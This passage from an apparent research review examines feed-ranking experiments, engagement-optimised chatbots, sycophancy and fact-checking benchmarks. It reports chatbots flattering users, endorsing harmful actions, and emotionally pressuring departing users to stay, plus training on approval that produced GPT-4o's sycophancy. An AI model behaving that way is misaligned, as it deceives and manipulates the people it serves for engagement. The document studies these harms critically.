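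In 2026, researchers similarly reported in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that X's feed promotes posts that conflict with users' values. They examined the feeds of 715 American users and found a stronger effect among Democrats, as 24matins reported in *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026). According to Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, the researchers suggested that the feed may promote these posts because people reply to posts they dislike. If this explanation is right, the worked example above is fairly realistic.

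Some people prefer ranked feeds. In YouGov's survey of Americans, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent algorithmic. Among the heaviest users, 44 per cent preferred the algorithm and 38 per cent did not. These users may use social media more because they like the ranking, or they may have grown used to it.

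### Switching the ranking off, and on

Posts that make people angry for a moment may have no lasting effect on their politics. Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tested this on both platforms during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, which changed the political posts they saw and made them use the platforms less. It had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on affective polarisation, the dislike of the other party's supporters. Other experiments removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and political attitudes again did not change. These results, published in 2023, are strong evidence against the view that Facebook's ranking was making Americans hate each other.

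Critics have questioned how much the Meta experiments prove. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, pointed out that switching off a ranking system may not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, they ran an independent experiment on X, randomly assigning 4,965 users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks.

The 3,759 people who had started on the ranked feed showed no significant change in political attitudes when they switched to the chronological one, as in the Meta experiment. When the 1,206 who had started on the chronological feed moved to the ranked one, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republicans' policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively.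 They were also less likely to reduce their use of X.

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arose because users follow accounts the ranking system shows them and keep seeing those accounts after they switch it off. People who moved to the ranked feed did start to follow more conservative activists. The ranked feed also contained 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one, and 27 per cent more from political activists. However, the people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

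The X experiment doesn't fully support the critics either. Neither switch affected affective polarisation, party loyalty or wellbeing. The shift towards conservative opinions may also be due to the posts available on X or to what its owner wants, rather than to engagement optimisation. The same ranking method on another platform might shift opinions to the left or not at all.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, made an argument that also applies to all these experiments: people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and this gradually changes what is available to everyone. A politician who learns that insults spread will write more of them, and users with a chronological feed will see them too. Changing the feeds of a few thousand volunteers does not change that politician's incentives. This is a good reason to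 think that short experiments may underestimate the effect of ranking, but it does not show that the underestimate is large.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) studies this kind of feedback with simulations and two controlled experiments. In one experiment, a personalised ranking that rewarded engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. The experiment tested the two features together, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from rewarding engagement alone.

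### Reranking feeds with language models

Turning ranking off is a crude test because it changes almost everything in a feed at once. A language model can instead identify one kind of post and change its position in the feed, which was hardly practical at scale before about 2023. This method is the most direct contribution NLP researchers have made to the problem so far.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that intercepts a user's X feed and sends the posts to a language model. The model checks each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counts as polarising if it expresses at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

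The experiment, which *Science* published in 2025 under a different title, involved 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants used their feeds normally for three days. For the next week, the extension moved polarising posts down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while the rest kept their usual feeds. Everyone rated their feelings towards the opposing party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

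People who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compared differences of this size to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Both estimates are imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first. Participants who saw fewer polarising posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the effect had faded by the final survey.

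Church and colleagues had warned that a company could use a perfect toxicity classifier to promote toxic posts. Half of this experiment did roughly that, and it made people more hostile. It is less clear whether a company would profit from doing so. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and thought that any effect was probably small. When the extension hid polarising posts, participants shared 0.46 per cent of posts, compared with 0.74 per cent in the control group. When it added them, participants shared 1.07 per cent, compared with 0.52 per cent in that half's control group. Those differences could be chance, but if they were real, they would matter to a company that depends on advertising.

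In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. It lasted six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, and compared five ways of changing the feed, three of which had won a competition among researchers.

| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
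| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news on matching topics from 95 credible outlets | −0.044 SD |

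Taken together, the five rankers reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because they became cooler towards their own. These effects are very small. Stray and colleagues expected larger effects if a platform changed everybody's feed, because writers would adapt and the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

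Only three of the trial's ten main outcomes changed significantly, so one of them could be due to chance, although the polarisation result fits what Piccardi and colleagues had found. There was no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Add News was meant to improve knowledge but reduced polarisation instead. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes both made people's reported experience of the platforms slightly worse.

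Whether companies could afford such changes depends partly on how the changes affect time spent. In the trial, participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Stray and colleagues concluded that a healthier feed need not conflict with a business model based on engagement. That may be true of X, but even a small drop in time spent can matter to a company with billions of users, and Facebook's managers would have no obvious reward for accepting it.

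Rerankers can also raise problems familiar from research on bias. Someone has to decide which attitudes count as antidemocratic, and a toxicity classifier that rates African American English as more offensive than other English would push posts written in it down everyone's feed. A user can switch off a browser extension, but if a platform used the same classifier, the people whose posts it ranked lower might never find out.

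### How much of the critics' case survives

The critics' third premise was that machine learning helped to cause the harm, and the evidence for this varies by harm. Ranking makes people use social media more, and on Twitter it showed people angrier posts than they would have seen from the accounts they chose to follow. On X, it also changed some political opinions. Its effect on hostility between parties is less clear. Switching a whole ranking system on or off made no difference, but moving the most hostile posts did. Perhaps ordinary ranking doesn't add enough of those posts to have an effect within a few weeks. The evidence on violence is about access to social media, so it doesn't show whether ranking made the violence worse.

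This research has a surprising gap on addiction. Allcott and colleagues measured overuse without changing the feed, and the reranking experiments changed the feed to reduce hostility. None of these studies tested whether a different ranking would bring people closer to the amount of use they wanted. NLP researchers could test this with tools they already have, by asking participants for their ideal screen time, reranking their feeds by what they say they value, and measuring whether their actual screen time moves closer to the ideal.

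The second premise, that products built for engagement do at least as much harm as biased systems, remains unproven. In the experiment that paid people to cut down their use, overall wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. Happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for all American users. They also cited estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, so people can overuse a product and still value it.

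Those figures cover adults with an average age of 34, whereas much of the political argument, and many of the lawsuits over addictive design, concern children. The figures also leave out harm to people other than the user. If the outage study is right, attacks on refugees could outweigh all the wasted time, but they would count fully towards the second premise only if engagement ranking, not just Facebook's existence, had helped to cause them. A woman rejected by a biased CV filter may lose far more than $4.62, but there are 254 million American social media users, and nobody has added up the losses from biased filters in the same way.

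## Engagement and emotional dependence in chatbots

Because a chatbot writes its own replies, a company can train it to produce whatever keeps a user talking, whereas a feed can only rank posts that people have already written. Some NLP researchers have trained chatbots this way and published the method.

Engagement optimisation, sycophancy and emotional dependence are easy to confuse. Developers optimise for engagement when they train or tune a system to increase its use. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Users are emotionally dependent when they rely on a chatbot for comfort or company, find it hard to give up and let it displace other support. The three can occur together, but they don't have to. A chatbot that ends every reply with a cliffhanger raises engagement without flattering anyone. A model may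 praise a bad business plan to someone who then never uses it again. A widower may come to depend on a chatbot even if its developers never measured how long he talked to it.

### A reward model for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app on which millions of people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these chatbots more engaging. Their main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of messages users sent per conversation. They assumed that people who enjoy a chatbot talk to it for longer and come back more often.

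Paying people to rate replies is slow and expensive, so the researchers took their labels from users' behaviour. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. They also treated a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to ask for a different one. The table applies these rules to an invented six-turn conversation about a bad day at work, with 1 for "engaging" and 0 for "not engaging".

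| Chatbot's reply | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 2 and not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks what happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Sympathises | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Changes the subject (user asks for another reply) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Tells the user they did nothing wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Offers to reveal a secret | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Wishes the user good night | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The good-night message gets 0 in every column, although it may be the best reply to someone who needs to sleep. With K = 1, the offer of a secret gets 1 because the user stayed to hear it. The labels are the same whether a user left out of boredom or had a bus to catch. Much of this noise would average out over millions of conversations, but replies that regularly delay people's departure would still score higher for it.

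Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict such labels from a reply and the conversation before it. They left the chatbot unchanged. For each user message, it drafted four replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The approach came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's method for making models more helpful by training them on people's preferences, so the labels were the main novelty.

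The researchers trained a reward model on 12 million examples to predict whether the user would reply again. In live tests, it lengthened conversations by about 51 per cent. The abstract gives the increase as "up to 70%", but the largest increase in the text and tables is 54 per cent, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. To measure retention, the researchers gave different versions to groups of at least 10,000 new users and recorded how many were still using the app 30 days later. The table compares three reward models with no reward model.

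| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The abstract says that the 70 per cent increase in conversation length "translates to" a rise of more than 30 per cent in retention. But the version with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8 per cent, and the version that lengthened them most did the least for retention. Prolonging a conversation is evidently different from getting users to return. Asking for another reply is a fairly direct sign of dissatisfaction, so some of the users who returned may simply have been getting better replies.

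Irvine and colleagues did not discuss harm to users, although their data gave them reason to. Of 531,044 conversations on the platform on one day in October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 0.1 per cent, or roughly 500, had more than 5,000. The researchers left out conversations with more than 100 messages because a few very long ones make an average unstable. This was statistically reasonable, but it removed the conversations most likely to involve overuse.

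### XiaoIce and Zo

Microsoft had pursued the same goal for years. In 2014 it launched XiaoIce, a chatbot with the persona of an 18-year-old girl, in China. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that it had attracted over 660 million users. Zhou and colleagues treated each conversation as a series of decisions about what to say next, and designed the system to maximise the expected number of turns per session. XiaoIce averaged 23 turns, compared with 14.6 for the latest systems in Amazon's open competition for social chatbots. *Computational Linguistics*, the ACL's own journal, later published the article, so this was not a fringe interest. A survey of the field, *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), describes the same measure without objecting to it.

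Zhou and colleagues defended the measure by separating short-term from long-term engagement. A chatbot can prolong a conversation by repeatedly asking what the user means, but people soon stop talking to it. Booking a concert ticket quickly shortens the session but earns the user's trust. They therefore averaged the number of turns over periods of one to six months. This discourages crude tricks, but it would not distinguish someone who benefits from XiaoIce for six months from someone who wants to stop and can't.

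Unlike Irvine and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues considered harm. They wrote that users "might become addicted" because XiaoIce's personality was better than any real person's. The system could force a break if a session went on long enough to threaten someone's health, and could suggest sleep to a user who started a long activity at 2 a.m. Both measures work against the score that the system was built to maximise. In one of their sample conversations, a tired user says good night in her first message, XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet, and the two continue for more than 30 exchanges, even though XiaoIce also suggests going to bed. Zhou and colleagues presented this as empathy, since the user had recently broken up with her boyfriend and ended the conversation more confident, but it could equally be an example of a chatbot keeping a tired person awake.

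Zo, a related chatbot, ran on North American messaging platforms from 2016 to 2019. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) describe a study of the complete chat logs of 2,000 users, which identified seven main motivations for talking to Zo. One purpose was to learn how to increase engagement among users with each motivation. Brinkman and Grudin suggest that newer chatbots might also benefit from being more engaging, because they are expensive to run and lack a clear source of revenue, but also ask whether such systems should be less engaging.

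### How training on approval produces flattery

A company can build a sycophantic chatbot unintentionally. Suppose a user asks whether to send her sister an angry letter. The chatbot could point out that the letter is unfair, or it could praise her honesty. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Quality, according to experts | Likely approval by users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises the letter | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
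| Praises the letter | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

If developers train a chatbot on quality alone, they reward the criticism over the praise. Giving users' approval equal weight reverses this and makes similar praise more likely in other conversations. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not whether the answer was useful or merely pleasant.

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal,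 which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company later added such tests to its release process and said it would treat personality problems as possible grounds for delaying a launch.

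This is OpenAI's own account, and the company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The case also isn't direct evidence of engagement optimisation, because the new signal measured approval and not time spent. But OpenAI's trials with users also record how much people use each version. A company that repeatedly picks the version people like and use most will select for engagement, even if no reward signal measures it.

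### What agreeable advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, on questions about personal life. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every case, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51 per cent of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

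The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of their behaviour. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers better and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, half of those given sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

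Labelling advice as AI-generated would probably not do much to protect people from flattery. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery influenced their judgement just as much.

There was no neutral group, so some of the 25 per cent gap could reflect the effect of criticism rather than flattery. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. They also measured intentions immediately after one conversation, so the results don't show whether anyone failed to make up with a friend or went back to the chatbot. Still, the experiments show that people can prefer advice that makes them less willing to apologise, which is a serious problem for any training method that relies on their preferences.

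### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps allow a more direct test of addictive design, because many users say goodbye before leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in about 12 to 23 per cent of conversations on three chatbots. They then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

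On five of the apps in the audit, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies to departing users were emotionally manipulative. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although its researchers had published a method for prolonging conversations. Their paper does not show what the company was using two years later, and the audit does not show whether any company intended its chatbots to manipulate users. A model that has learned from romantic fiction might plead with a departing user because characters in novels do.

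The definition of manipulation was also broad. The most common type, about a third of cases, made users feel they were leaving too soon, which a friend might also do out of politeness. Other replies are harder to excuse, such as claims that the chatbot exists only for the user or descriptions of it grabbing the user's arm.

De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether these replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could stay for up to ten more minutes.

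| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Pretends to hold the user back by force | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

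The paper's headline claim that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times comes from the rise from 0.23 to 3.60 messages. Time spent rose about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. Those who received the hint stayed out of curiosity, while others wrote back in anger, often to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In three-quarters of 250 conversations where people kept writing, they said again that they wanted to leave.

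This is a less clear example of addictive design than it seems, because the participants said goodbye on the researchers' instructions and may not have minded staying. One short conversation also cannot show dependence. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app, which fits the gap between conversation length and retention in Chai's data. A company that wants to keep its subscribers may therefore have a commercial reason to let people end a conversation when they want to.

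### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

The largest trial in this area came from MIT and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. A companion paper from OpenAI, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), states that each person who finished received $100.

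Over the month, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used it. Fang and colleagues acknowledged that holidays or the season might be responsible, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) makes the same criticism.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is a correlation, since people chose how long to talk. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result.

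More surprisingly, people randomly assigned to the expressive voice, the most human-sounding version, scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence than those assigned to text. Those assigned to the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower. Both figures hold time spent constant, but people used the expressive voice for longer, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. The figures therefore leave out one of the main ways a voice could make people dependent, which is by increasing use. The advantages of voice also faded among people who talked for longer.

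All these effects were small, and participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, barely more than the minimum. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. After the first week, the average score for dependence was 1.45 out of 5. Over 70 per cent of participants had never used a companion app. The trial is therefore reassuring about brief daily use of a general-purpose chatbot, but it provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with an artificial partner.

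### People who say they are addicted

Those people are easier to find on Reddit. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* collected posts and comments from 14 forums up to April 2025 and kept 334 in which people described their own addictive use. It classified 125 as escapist role play, 86 as pseudosocial companions and 13 as epistemic rabbit holes, where people pursue one question after another. Most of the rest gave too little detail to classify.

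Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55 per cent described constant preoccupation with chatbots, 32 per cent conflict with work or other activities, 23 per cent relapse and 19 per cent withdrawal. One person repeatedly deleted an app and downloaded it again. The researchers thought the underlying attraction was that users could get whatever they wanted with very little effort, which they compared to having a genie. Role players blamed the ability to customise characters and start endless new stories, while people with artificial companions more often blamed agreeableness. Sycophancy therefore seems to matter more for some types of dependence than for others, and removing it might do little for someone absorbed in a fantasy world.

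Some of the pressure on users to stay came from the interface rather than the model. In 2025, Character.AI warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", a message the company could remove without any research.

The posts show that some people experience their chatbot use as a serious problem, but not how common this is, because the researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked". No one examined the writers or confirmed their accounts. Critics cited in the study doubt that chatbot addiction is a useful category, because there is little evidence that it impairs people's lives. A forum of people trying to quit probably contains the worst cases, and perhaps some exaggeration, while people who are dependent but content would have no reason to post there.

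### Lonely users and the value of a long conversation

Chatbots also help people. De Freitas and colleagues, who identified the manipulative farewells, had earlier found that AI companions reduce loneliness, largely because users feel heard. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and asked eight of them to keep diaries for four weeks. Several participants had lost access to therapy or could not afford it, and others did not want to burden their friends. They valued being able to put their feelings into words at any hour without being judged.

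Many had started with work or practical tasks and moved on to personal problems without noticing. Some became dependent, or worried that the chatbot heard only their side of a story, but kept using it because they had no good alternative. For such people, it is fairer to compare the chatbot with no support than with a therapist or a close friend. Vecchione and colleagues also point out that employees of the companies concerned wrote several of the early studies reporting benefits from mental health chatbots.

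The same person can benefit from a chatbot and depend on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher for problematic use. It also describes a study of Replika users who felt intense loss when the company changed or ended their companion's behaviour. A chatbot may help a lonely person in the short term, but depending on it may still harm them because the company can change it suddenly.

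This makes conversation length harder to use as evidence of harm. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier paper on Microsoft's chatbot, claims that long sessions "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users". That is often plausible, since people don't usually spend an hour talking to something they find useless. But the longest session it reports from China lasted 7,151 turns and 29 and a half hours, an average of one turn every 15 seconds. The length of that session doesn't show that the user benefited from it, just as a long stay at a casino doesn't show that a gambler did.

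Conversation length alone cannot show whether users are dependent, and questionnaires can miss dependence because people may not recognise it or may be embarrassed to admit it. As with feeds, a better test would randomly give people a chatbot with or without a reward model for conversation length, then compare how much they used it with how much they had planned to. None of the studies of chatbot users described above did this, although Chai's trials did assign users randomly.

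### Tests for manipulative behaviour

To avoid these problems, a company would need to detect them before release. The DarkBench benchmark tests language models for manipulative behaviour, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands. Its developers wrote some example prompts by hand, used a language model to help produce more, and used another to judge the answers. Companies can therefore easily repeat the test whenever they update a model.

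Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, criticised DarkBench for leaving out users, who may not notice manipulation or may not mind it. They extended the idea of dark patterns from screen design to chatbots' replies, whether or not anyone intended the manipulation. They showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative answer and a neutral one. Participants readily spotted invasions of privacy and false claims of authority, but often took flattery and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour. A few preferred the manipulative answers because they found them comforting or entertaining.

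Their study is too small to give reliable rates, but it suggests that companies cannot depend on complaints to reveal these problems. It also shows that such a benchmark is hard to interpret, because a judge model can identify a flattering answer, but whether the flattery harms anyone depends on who reads it and how often. DarkPatterns-LLM, which also tests for emotional manipulation, has the same limitation. The audit of farewells is closer to real use because it tested actual apps, though only after four exchanges. Long conversations, where dependence would develop, are much harder to test.

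Most of this evidence came from outside NLP. Shi and colleagues published at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. De Freitas works at a business school and wrote for people in marketing, and Fang and colleagues were mostly at the MIT Media Lab. Cheng and colleagues, who published in *Science*, are a partial exception because their group included Dan Jurafsky, a prominent NLP researcher. The methods for raising engagement, by contrast, came from people who build language systems, including two from a machine learning laboratory at Cambridge who worked on the Chai paper.

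NLP researchers could use the same methods for the opposite purpose. Irvine and colleagues released a data set of 50 million partial conversations that records how many more messages each user sent. A researcher could use it to train two reward models, one on all the replies and one that ignores everything after a user says goodbye. Running both through De Freitas and colleagues' farewell test would show whether the choice of labels makes a chatbot pressure users to stay. This would not require a company's permission or new user data, and it would address a cause of the behaviour that a benchmark can only detect.

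## Misinformation: detection, fact-checking and their effects

NLP researchers have published thousands of papers on misinformation, so the important question is whether that work has done any good. Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the intent. Disinformation is the deliberate kind, such as a seller's post promoting a fake COVID-19 cure they invented. Someone who believes in the cure may share the same message, so a classifier that uses only the text cannot distinguish deliberate deception from honest error.

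Bias is a different problem from misinformation. A CV filter can treat women unfairly without stating anything false, and a false rumour about a new tax need not demean any group. A language model's factual errors overlap with misinformation but have a different remedy. If a chatbot invents a court case, one user sees the mistake, and the developer can make such mistakes rarer by retraining the model or connecting it to a search engine. Retraining will not stop other people from repeating the invented case once the user has published it.

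### One claim, four steps

During the pandemic, a claim circulated that making the COVID-19 vaccine could kill half a million sharks. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, used it to show what automated fact-checkers find difficult. A complete system would handle the claim in four steps:

1. **Find a claim worth checking.** The system scans posts and picks out this one, because it states a fact, could reach many people and might put them off vaccination.
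2. **Retrieve evidence.** It searches for documents about vaccines, sharks and squalene, an oil that manufacturers harvest from sharks.
3. **Judge.** It compares the documents with the claim and chooses a verdict.
4. **Explain.** It writes a justification, such as that the claim wrongly assumes COVID-19 vaccines use squalene.

The possible verdicts vary by benchmark. FEVER, which is built from Wikipedia sentences, has three: supported, refuted and not enough information. AVeriTeC, a newer benchmark of real claims, adds a fourth for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The last step now extends to writing whole fact-checking articles, the task in a competition whose entry *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes.

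### Claims that nobody has refuted yet

The second step is harder when a claim is new. A system can refute one false claim in FEVER, that Telemundo is an English-language television network, by looking up Telemundo. But on the day the shark claim appeared, nobody had any reason to have written that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Professional fact-checkers refuted the claim by working out why someone had made it and showing that the reason was wrong.

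Glockner and colleagues examined how the fact-checking organisations PolitiFact and Snopes refuted 100 false claims. They set aside 25 that involved things like doctored images or scam websites. The table shows the main strategy for refuting the other 75.

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's reasoning or source did not support it | 35 |
| Found evidence that contradicted it directly | 20 |
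| Traced it to an unreliable source, such as a satirical article | 14 |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied entirely on experts | 1 |

The automated methods of the time could, in principle, refute only the 20 claims with direct counter-evidence. Refuting most of the others would require knowing where the claim came from. For example, one false post described a protest in the Netherlands about gas extraction as a protest against COVID-19 measures. An accurate report of the gas protest refutes the post only if the reader knows that both describe the same event.

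Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 fact-checking data sets and found none realistic. Some contained invented or paraphrased claims. Others had real claims, but the evidence was insufficient or came from articles that fact-checkers had published after investigating. A system trained on such articles can learn to copy the verdict, which doesn't help with a new rumour that fact-checkers have not yet investigated.

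### Who would use the tools

Even an accurate fact-checking system needs users. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) examines the introductions of 100 highly cited papers to find out who the intended users are. Most of the papers presented the work as a way to limit misinformation, but 56 per cent were vague about how. Most commonly, in 31 per cent of papers, they proposed identifying false claims without explaining what would happen next. A platform might delete the post, attach a warning or send it to a journalist, and each response could have a different effect.

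Researchers named the people who would use the output in about half of cases when the intended use was clear, but in at most 7 per cent when it was vague. Their methods often did not fit their aims either. Among papers that aimed to replace professional fact-checkers, 81 per cent relied on classification and only 31 per cent included retrieving evidence, although finding and explaining evidence is most of a fact-checker's job.

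Schlichtkrull and colleagues had good reason to object to vague introductions, because nobody can test whether a tool works for its users if its designers have not decided who those users are. A paper with a vague introduction may still contain a useful method.

### What the systems could do by 2026

Researchers have responded to the criticism of their data. Schlichtkrull and Vlachos helped to create AVeriTeC, which contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports accuracies of 72 and 75 per cent for two leading systems. Even a system that checks nothing can score fairly well, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be false. In a sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims, a program that always answered "refuted" would have been right 66 per cent of the time, according to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026).

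A stricter score counts a verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence for it. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports that the winner of a 2025 competition scored 0.33 out of 1 on this measure. The organisers wanted efficient systems built on openly available models, so the result understates what the best commercial models could do.

Hindsight can still inflate scores. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, dated the evidence supplied with AVeriTeC and gave a model either all of it or only what predated the claim. Accuracy was 84 per cent with all the evidence and 78 per cent with only the earlier evidence. About half of this gap came from hindsight. The rest arose because many claims had little or no evidence that the researchers could date to before the claim.

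They also tested whether a model remembered the answers from its training. They gave it claims without evidence and hid the names of people, places and organisations. Overall accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points, but the share of true claims it recognised as true fell from 42 to 13 per cent. Without the names, the model labelled nearly every claim false, and most claims in this benchmark are false.

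*VeriTaS*, a benchmark updated every quarter, avoids many of these problems. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) used it to test models on 1,000 claims from the first three months of 2026, after the models' training data ended. Half the claims were acceptable and half were false or misleading, so a program that always gave the same answer would score about 50 per cent. The rules excluded evidence published after the claim. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash judged about 90.5 per cent of the claims correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 about 89.6 per cent.

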